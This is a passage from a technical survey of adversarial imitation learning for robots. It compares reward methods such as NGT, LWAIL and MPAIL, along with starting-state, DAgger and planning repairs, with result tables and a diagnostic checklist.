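which lowers the error on the demonstrations and raises it on the learner's data. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner acts, and the program stores the transitions in a replay buffer without rewards.
2. The program draws one batch from the demonstrations and one from the buffer, and updates the predictor on both.
3. It draws transitions from the buffer and calculates their rewards, exp(−h(x)), with the latest predictor.
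4. It rescales these rewards and updates the policy and the value estimates.

If the slope of h is at most 1, the minimum of this objective is the negative of the Wasserstein distance, so h plays the role of f in the dual. NGT controls the slope approximately with spectral normalisation and does not need a gradient penalty. Even if the predictor, the random network and the loss each have a slope of at most 1, the paper's bound on the slope of h is 2. Blondé and colleagues found that keeping the slope roughly constant was enough, but training collapsed when they removed the normalisation.

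The exponential could make NGT's reward fade just as RED's does. Rescaling counteracts this by dividing each batch of rewards by the gap between its 5th and 95th percentiles. If almost all the rewards in a batch lie between 0.001 and 0.003, the division stretches them over a range of about 1, so the policy can learn from the differences. It would also stretch any errors in the rewards by the same factor, which is a risk when all the states in a batch are equally bad.

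The experiments used 1, 4 or 11 demonstrations, thinned to 50 state-action pairs each, and four training seeds. NGT matched the expert on tasks ranging from HalfCheetah to Humanoid. It learned to walk on Humanoid from as few as 20 transitions, even without the expert's actions. DiffAIL was the only other adversarial method that made progress on that task. Its discriminator is based on a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data.

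A version of RED with the same rescaling did worse than NGT, which supports the argument for negative examples. A standard Wasserstein discriminator also did worse, even though in theory it estimates the same distance, so Blondé and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance alone cannot explain NGT's advantage. One possible reason for the advantage is that the fixed random network anchors the predictor's outputs and keeps h from growing too large.

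Simpler losses failed on Humanoid, so NGT used one in which the predictor outputs a probability distribution over 21 bins for each number it has to match. The other methods were not tuned for individual tasks, so the comparison on Humanoid somewhat favours NGT. NGT's reward also changes whenever the predictor trains on new learner data, so the learner lacks the fixed target that RED and NEAR provide. These methods may be unnecessary when enough data are available, since behavioural cloning performed very well on Humanoid with 11 full demonstrations, or about 11,000 pairs.

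### Measuring distance by reachability

NGT still measures distance in the original coordinates. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) changes the coordinates so that states are close together when the learner has similar prospects from them. The method, LWAIL, needs only the expert's states and a small set of transitions from random behaviour.

It learns the new coordinates from a value function V(s, s₊, z), the expected discounted number of visits to state s₊ by a learner that starts in s and tries to reach z. The network has the form

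V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊),

where φ(s) is a vector that represents the starting state. If two states have the same φ, the network predicts the same future visits from both, whatever the goal. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have different futures, so their vectors should differ even though their coordinates are similar. The steps are:

1. Collect 10,000 transitions with a random policy, or take them from an existing dataset.
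2. Train V on these transitions. This needs no actions or rewards.
3. Freeze φ and train a Wasserstein discriminator f on pairs of consecutive states, (φ(s), φ(s′)), from the expert and the untrained policy. A gradient penalty limits its slope.
4. Let the learner practise with the reward 1/(1 + e^f), which is high where f is low, and update f every 4,000 steps.

The gradient penalty now limits the slope in the new space, so the Wasserstein distance uses the distance between φ vectors. Yang and colleagues support the choice of φ with a theorem that, in nearly deterministic environments, the occupancy of a transition is approximately a linear function of φ(s). But the coefficients in the proof depend on the transition, so the theorem does not establish a single linear formula for all states. It also does not prove that distances between φ vectors match travel times between states, so the support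 for the method is mainly experimental.

#### Plots and reward maps

As one piece of evidence, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the states of one trajectory for each of four simulated bodies, first in the original coordinates and then in the latent space. They joined consecutive states with lines and coloured each state by its true reward. They conclude that the latent space represents the dynamics much better.

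The t-SNE plots can show whether consecutive states remain neighbours, but not whether states farther apart in the latent space take more steps to travel between. A direct test would sample many pairs of states, count the steps a good controller needs to get from one to the other, and calculate the rank correlation between that count and each type of distance.

The reward maps are easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues trained the discriminator with and without the latent space in a small U-shaped maze, then plotted the reward for a stationary ball at every position. Because the axes are the maze's real coordinates, the plots show whether the reward leads around the wall or through it. They report that the reward learned with the latent space better reflects which movements are possible. A policy trained on that reward also outperformed one trained on the true reward, which is given only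 at the goal and so offers little early guidance.

#### Starts away from the demonstrations

A test in two larger mazes bears more directly on support mismatch. Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the starting state, so the ball began in states missing from the demonstrations. The table shows normalised returns.

| Maze | Starting noise | With latent space | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0 | 144.6 | 117.9 |
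| Medium | 0.2 | 143.4 | −17.0 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 135.1 | −17.0 |
| Large | 0 | 156.7 | 148.3 |
| Large | 0.2 | 157.0 | −11.1 |
| Large | 0.5 | 157.1 | −11.1 |

Both versions solve the mazes without noise, but only the latent version solves them with noise, so a better distance can allow a learner to return to the demonstrated route. The task is simple, though, because the ball's state has only four numbers and random movement covers much of the maze. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the latent version scored 34.8 and the plain version 0.03, but an earlier method called SMODICE scored 44.4.

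#### Locomotion results

The locomotion tests used one full demonstration of 1,000 states, a million steps of practice and five training seeds. DIFO and OPOLO, two of the strongest baselines, also learn without the expert's actions, while GAIL received them.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWAIL | 108.8 | 90.4 | 106.5 | 90.5 | 99.1 |
| LWAIL without latent space | 108.3 | 86.0 | 62.4 | 40.7 | 74.4 |
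| DIFO | 98.5 | 78.6 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| OPOLO | 99.2 | 59.0 | 37.1 | 129.5 | 81.2 |
| GAIL | 7.8 | −0.3 | 2.1 | −2.0 | 1.9 |
| Expert | 113.2 | 88.4 | 106.8 | 117.0 | 106.4 |

LWAIL has the best average score but not the best score on every body. OPOLO does much better on Ant, and DiffAIL scored 133.9 on Walker2d, though that figure leaves out runs that collapsed. GAIL's scores are surprisingly low. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper and HalfCheetah with only 200 thinned pairs, although it had three times as much practice. The GAIL baseline here may have been poorly tuned.

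The comparison with and without the latent space is more informative because the rest of the method stays the same. The latent space makes almost no difference on Hopper but a large difference on Walker2d and Ant. But it does not improve every discriminator. Adding it to GAIL raised the average only from 1.9 to 2.5, and adding it to WDAIL, another Wasserstein method, lowered the average from 89.9 to 53.0.

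LWAIL's performance also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Replacing TD3, which learns from a replay buffer, with PPO, which learns from fresh episodes, lowered the average score from 99.1 to 24.9. Large random disturbances to the actions roughly halved the score, in line with the theorem's assumption of nearly deterministic dynamics.

Random data was an adequate basis for the latent space on these four bodies, even though a robot applying random torques never walks. Using data from a partly trained policy instead gave an average of 96.3, and expert data gave 97.2. Random data could be inadequate in a task where random behaviour never reaches the states that matter, such as those beyond a door the robot must unlock. Yang and colleagues did not test LWAIL on camera images.

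### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on how much data the experimenter has, whether it includes actions, and how far from the demonstrations the learner starts. The recommendations below come from experiments with different tasks and baselines, so they only suggest what to try first.

| Demonstrations | Actions recorded? | Starting policy | Try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of densely recorded pairs | Yes | None needed | Behavioural cloning | Errors may compound on long tasks |
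| One to four full episodes | Yes | Near the demonstrations, for example a clone | RED | The reward fades quickly with distance |
| A few thinned episodes | Yes | Random, but episodes start in demonstrated states | SAIL | It gives little help after the learner has moved far away |
| 20 to 550 thinned transitions | With or without | Random | NGT | The reward keeps changing, and complex bodies may need a special loss |
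| Twenty or more motion clips | No | Random, with episodes that start in recorded poses | NEAR or AMP | NEAR's return can drop when the noise level changes |
| One short motion clip | No | Random, with episodes that start in recorded poses | AMP | The discriminator may memorise the clip |
| One full episode | No | Random, or displaced from the demonstrated starts | LWAIL | Random data may miss important states |
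| Any number | With or without | Stuck in states that exploration never leaves | Different starting states or exploration | A better reward alone cannot help if the learner never finds a better state |

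## Changing where the learner starts and explores

A correct reward cannot help a learner that never reaches the better states. The walking robot that falls at step 20 never reaches the strides at step 500, so the reward for those strides has no effect on its policy. Some repairs therefore keep the form of the reward and change where the learner practises, where the expert demonstrates, or how the learner searches for its next action.

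### Starting episodes from demonstrated states

*DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy motion clips, introduced reference state initialisation. At the start of each episode, the program picks a random moment in a clip, puts the character in that state and lets the policy act from there. A character learning a backflip sometimes starts in mid-air, so it can experience landing before it has learned to jump.

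This creates overlap from the first round of training. If the starting states follow the expert's occupancy measure ρ_E, the learner's occupancy measure is ρ_π = (1 − γ)ρ_E + γq, where q is the distribution of states over all later steps. At γ = 0.99, ρ_π is at least 1 per cent of ρ_E in every state, however poor the policy is. The learner therefore covers all of the expert's states, though it can still visit states outside them.

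These starts also shorten the search for distant states. In the earlier example, random exploration had to find ten correct moves in a row, with three options for each. A learner that starts one move before the end succeeds once in three attempts on average, and can then learn the move before that. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. In the worst case, the practice that standard methods need grows exponentially with episode length, while starting from expert states makes the practice needed per training round grow only polynomially.

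But the deployed robot starts from its usual pose, not from a random point in the expert's stride. It may walk well from every demonstrated stride and still fall while speeding up from a standstill. Swamy and colleagues proved that a policy trained only from expert states can lose up to εT², where ε is its average training error per step, which is the same quadratic growth as in behavioural cloning.

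Their solution, FILTER, starts each episode from an expert state with probability α and from the normal starting state otherwise. In tests with 25 demonstrations, it learned faster than a strengthened version of GAIL in four of five environments. On simulated bodies, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, possibly because the learner also had to practise accelerating into the expert's gait. In mazes, where exploration was the main difficulty, α = 1 worked best. *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation* (2026) also used an even split between expert and normal starting states to train a robot to do flips.

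Swamy and colleagues trained the discriminator on separate, complete episodes, which worked better than training it on the partial ones. With this setup, the overlap helps train the policy but does not improve the discriminator's training data.

Recorded states can also be unusable as starting points. *InterMimic* (2025) found that errors in motion-capture data could make a character fail immediately, so it added states from earlier simulated episodes to the starting states. *DexDuet* (2026), which trains robot hands, starts from states that the policy visited in episodes that reached the end of the demonstration. It starts more often in the segments where the policy fails, but still starts some episodes at the first frame, where the final policy will begin.

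All these methods need a simulator that can place the robot in a chosen state, because it is hard to start a physical robot in mid-stride at full speed. An alternative is to put the expert's transitions in the learner's replay buffer, so that the value estimates include good states before the learner finds them. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) does this and also uses the expert's actions to estimate future rewards. The learner reached 70 per cent of the expert's performance 2.1 times faster than the baseline on HalfCheetah and 18 times faster on Hopper. The method needs recordings of the expert's actions, and the learner still has to reach the expert's states by itself.

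The learner does not need to start from demonstrated states when it can already reach them. In *Learning Robot Manipulation from Cross-Morphology Demonstration* (2023), removing both these starts and a reward for matching expert states improved final performance by about 10 per cent. The tasks were slow, and those with cloth took only three steps.

### Starting from a cloned policy

Behavioural cloning can bring the learner close to the demonstrations without resetting the simulator to particular states. The experimenter first trains a policy by cloning, then starts adversarial training from its weights. The robot may then walk for many steps in the first round instead of falling at once, but this advantage often disappears early in training.

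An untrained discriminator gives arbitrary rewards, so the first policy updates can make the clone worse. The clone then visits states that are easy to tell from the expert's, and the learner loses the examples of good behaviour it started with. *Adversarial Imitation Learning On Aggregated Data* (2023) calls this a vicious loop and pretrains the discriminator to avoid it. An untrained value function can also make the clone worse, even if the reward is correct, because many algorithms use its estimates to choose policy updates.

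Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analysed the effect of the initial reward. Their bound on the learner's shortfall includes a policy error, which cloning reduces, and a reward error, which it does not:

(1/K) × [(V_E − V_1 under the true reward) − (V_E − V_1 under the initial reward)].

Suppose the expert's value V_E is 100 higher than the clone's value V_1 under the true reward but 50 lower under the random initial reward. The reward error is then 15 after K = 10 training rounds and 0.15 after K = 1,000, so a bad initial reward matters most early in training.

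The team's method, CoPT-AIL, uses the clone to initialise the reward as well. The initial reward for an action is log π_BC(a|s), the log probability that the clone assigns to it. This works because, for an expert that usually but not always picks the best action,

log π_E(a|s) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − V(s).

Over an episode, all the V terms cancel except the one at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. The log probability therefore ranks policies in the same order as the true reward r.

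On eight simulated control tasks with three seeds each, pretraining only the policy, by cloning, gave about the same learning speed as no pretraining and was unstable on two tasks. CoPT-AIL learned faster and more reliably. Its guarantee depends on the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's visit frequency to the expert's. This ratio is infinite if the clone visits a state the expert never does, so the guarantee does not cover a clone that has left the expert's support. The clone's log probabilities are also extrapolations in such states.

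Another possible cause is the clone's training. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) points out that cloning usually holds back some demonstrations for validation, and that networks first trained on part of a dataset can generalise worse after training on all of it. This explanation draws on studies outside imitation learning.

A simple precaution is to freeze the clone while the discriminator and value function train on its episodes. Diwan and colleagues found that a discriminator soon learns to separate a frozen policy from the expert perfectly, so this phase should be short. Starting from a clone is most promising when the reward gives little early guidance, as with the sparse game reward used by Sohm and colleagues.

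### Demonstrating in the learner's own states

If the learner keeps reaching states that the demonstrations lack, the expert can demonstrate what to do there. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, starts from a cloned policy. In each round, it runs the learner, has the expert label the visited states with the actions to take, and retrains on all the data so far. In early rounds, the expert may also take over at random steps so that the data contain fewer irrelevant mistakes. After the last round, the experimenter keeps the policy that does best in validation.

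DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, which studies a learner that faces a new loss each round. Here the loss F_n(π) is how often π disagrees with the expert in the states that the n-th policy visits. The regret compares the policies used with the best single policy in hindsight:

Reg(N) = Σ_n F_n(π_n) − min_π Σ_n F_n(π).

Li and Zhang restate the result for a policy drawn at random from the N rounds. If J is the total cost of an episode, then

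J(π) − J(π_E) ≤ uT × (ε_N + Reg(N)/N).

As before, u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on all the states collected. If u = 5, T = 1,000, and both ε_N and the average regret are 0.001, the excess cost is at most 10. The average regret shrinks towards zero for suitable algorithms, including DAgger's retraining on all the data if the loss is strongly convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the guarantee is only a guide for most robots.

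Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were so similar that they included no recoveries. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned character often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away and its recordings included no examples of getting free.

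The main drawback is that the expert must be available during training and able to choose actions in states it did not reach itself. A controller in a simulator can do this easily. A human can correct steering, but an actor in a motion-capture suit cannot specify the torques a falling robot should apply. An expert that never learned to get up may also give poor action labels for a robot on the floor.

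How this cost is counted affects whether DAgger is worthwhile. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) explains that when cost is counted per episode, no method can improve on cloning in general, but it proves that a variant of DAgger can beat cloning when cost is counted per labelled state and the expert can easily recover from mistakes.

An expert who can't label individual states may still be able to give new demonstrations from chosen starting points. *Mulligan* (2026) starts some of these demonstrations in the exact initial states from which the deployed policy failed, and others in untried ones. *DISEIL* (2026) groups similar failures and chooses a start for the next demonstration that should cover as many of them as possible. It measures success on starting states that it never uses to collect data.

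*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) compared targeted and uniform data collection for an indoor navigation system. Adding 40,000 samples from failure-prone places reduced the failure rate from 46 to 18 per cent, while adding the same number of uniformly collected samples reduced it only to 34 per cent. For a walking robot that typically leaves the demonstrated states at step 14, the expert could take over in states the learner reaches around steps 10 to 14.

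Adding such recordings to an adversarial method also changes the distribution the learner has to match. If a fifth of the expert data shows a robot regaining its balance, a learner that never stumbles no longer matches the data, and the discriminator may reward stumbling. Starting a fifth of the learner's episodes in the same unbalanced states avoids this.

### Planning with the learned reward

A policy network has to generalise to an unfamiliar state from what it learned elsewhere, whereas a planner can compare possible actions when it gets there. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, replaced GAIL's policy network with a planner. Their method, MPAIL, learns from recorded states without actions. At every time step, it does the following:

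1. Shift the previous plan forward by one step and add random noise to create 512 candidate plans, each ten actions long.
2. Use a model of the robot's dynamics to predict the states each plan would lead to.
3. Score each plan by adding the discriminator's logits for the predicted transitions to a value function's estimate of the rewards that follow.
4. Average the plans, with exponentially more weight on those with higher scores, and sample again around this average. Make five such passes.
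5. Carry out the first action of the final plan, then plan again from the next state.

Between batches of episodes, the program trains the discriminator on real transitions, much as GAIL does, and fits the value function to the rewards the learner collected.

#### The navigation test

The main test used a simulated car whose state had 12 numbers for its position, orientation and speeds. It started within about a metre of (0, 0) and had to drive to (10, 10), with coordinates in metres. The planner used a simple dynamics model that ignored wheel slip and suspension. The expert sometimes circled near the goal instead of stopping there, and Han and colleagues kept this behaviour in the demonstrations because it was harder to imitate.

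The circling can trap a learner, which may start to circle around the origin and so copy the expert's turning in the wrong place. If it doesn't explore enough, it never gets back to the demonstrated route and training collapses. AIRL failed to learn both the drive and the circling. MPAIL learned the task with less than half as much practice as GAIL.

Han and colleagues then tested learners trained on only four demonstrations. They placed the cars at random positions and orientations in a 40 by 40 metre box centred on the origin, and ran each car for 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. The demonstrations lay mainly between the origin and the goal. MPAIL handled many more of these starts than GAIL did. Many GAIL cars stayed near the demonstrated route without reaching the goal, often just because they started facing the wrong way.

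The planner looked at most 3 metres ahead, so it relied on the learned value function to find a goal up to about 42 metres away. If it planned in the same 0.1-second steps, the car's top speed was about 3 metres per second, and it could travel about 30 metres in an episode. About 13 per cent of the box is further than that from the goal, so some cars could not have reached it.

To measure how unfamiliar each start was, the team fitted a single Gaussian distribution to the expert's states and used the log density of the starting state as an energy score, which they compared with the reward at the end of the episode. They acknowledge that GAIL earned less than expected even from starts classed as familiar, and suggest that its policy may have forgotten how to behave there. The score may also be inaccurate, because a single Gaussian fits circular paths poorly. The team suggests using the discriminator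 to measure unfamiliarity in future work.

#### Did the reward contain unused information?

Han and colleagues conclude that adversarial methods waste the learned reward by discarding it at deployment. If they are right, the reward contained information about states outside the demonstrations, and GAIL's single policy did not use it. But MPAIL's planner also had a dynamics model, which alone could explain the difference between MPAIL and GAIL.

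A version of MPAIL that learned its dynamics model during training had access to the same information as GAIL. It still did clearly better than GAIL in the 40-metre box, though it took longer routes than the original MPAIL when it started far away. Having a dynamics model supplied in advance therefore doesn't fully explain MPAIL's advantage. But the two methods also used different reward formulas and collected different practice data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method uses the reward.

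A test on a small physical car used GAIL's own reward. All the methods trained in simulation from one recorded drive. The table shows each method's best five laps.

| Method | Mean distance from the expert's path (m) | Largest distance (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| Planner with GAIL's reward | 0.37 | 1.28 | 0.30 |
| MPAIL | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

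With the same reward, the planner followed the path more closely on average than GAIL's policy. This is the most direct evidence that the reward contained useful information the policy did not use. However, the planner had to be tuned by hand, and the car did not start far from the demonstrations in the test. Adding GAIL's value function made the planner worse.

Another experiment removed parts of MPAIL's scoring. Without the value function, a car that left the demonstrated states did not return until random sampling found a way back. The discriminator's reward alone gave little guidance there. The useful information about distant states therefore seems to have been in the value function, which learns from practice which states lead to reward later.

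Experiments with a follow-up method, MPAIL2, separate the effect of planning from that of the dynamics model more cleanly. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) used MPAIL2 to train robot arms without simulation or a prior model. They compared MPAIL2 with a version that kept the learned dynamics model but acted through a policy network. At the best saved checkpoint, planning raised success from 64 to 100 per cent on pushing a block and from 16 to 82 per cent on picking up and placing an object. At the last checkpoint, it raised success on the same tasks from 34 to 62 per cent and from 16 to 68 per cent. Planning therefore helped even when both versions had a dynamics model, but the experiments did not test distant starts.

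Together, these results support a narrower conclusion than the original reading, namely that a planner can make better use of a learned reward than a policy network does, but also needs a good value function when it is far from the demonstrations. A further experiment could be to train GAIL from starts throughout the 40-metre box. If its policy then matched MPAIL, lack of training from those starts would explain much of the original gap.

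Planning also becomes harder as the number of actions grows. A ten-step plan for a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors contains 80 numbers. Han and colleagues report that MPAIL learned to walk on this robot but had difficulty matching the performance of a policy network. A plan of the same length for the six-motor walking robot would contain 60 numbers, so planning is not an obvious first choice for it.

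### Choosing a repair for each cause

The following sequence starts with the causes that are easiest to rule out:

1. **The mismatch appears in the replay buffer but not in fresh episodes.** Shorten the buffer or give old samples less weight.
2. **The mismatch shrinks when the learner uses its average action.** Reduce the exploration noise as training progresses.
3. **The discriminator rejects expert episodes it did not train on.** Record more demonstrations. If that is impossible, regularise the discriminator or make it smaller.
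4. **The learner has different sensors, action limits or dynamics.** Recalibrate the sensors or remove inputs that reveal the difference. For different action limits, compare states separated by longer gaps. For different dynamics, imitate transitions that the learner can produce, as the advisor of Gangwani and colleagues does.
5. **The reward does not rank recent learner episodes correctly.** Repair the discriminator or use a reward based on distance before changing the starts.
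6. **The reward ranks episodes correctly, but an untrained policy makes no progress.** In a simulator, start half the episodes from demonstrated states. On a physical robot, put expert transitions in the replay buffer, or start from a clone with a pretrained reward.
7. **The learner succeeds from demonstrated states but fails from its normal start.** Increase the share of normal starts and add demonstrations of the opening steps.
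8. **The learner drifts into states from which the expert can recover.** Use DAgger if the expert can label those states, or record new demonstrations that start there. If neither is possible, try planning, provided that the robot has few motors and its dynamics are known or easy to learn.
9. **The expert cannot recover either.** Place corrective demonstrations before the point of no return. If the robot must also learn to get up, it needs a different expert or a separate reward for that task.
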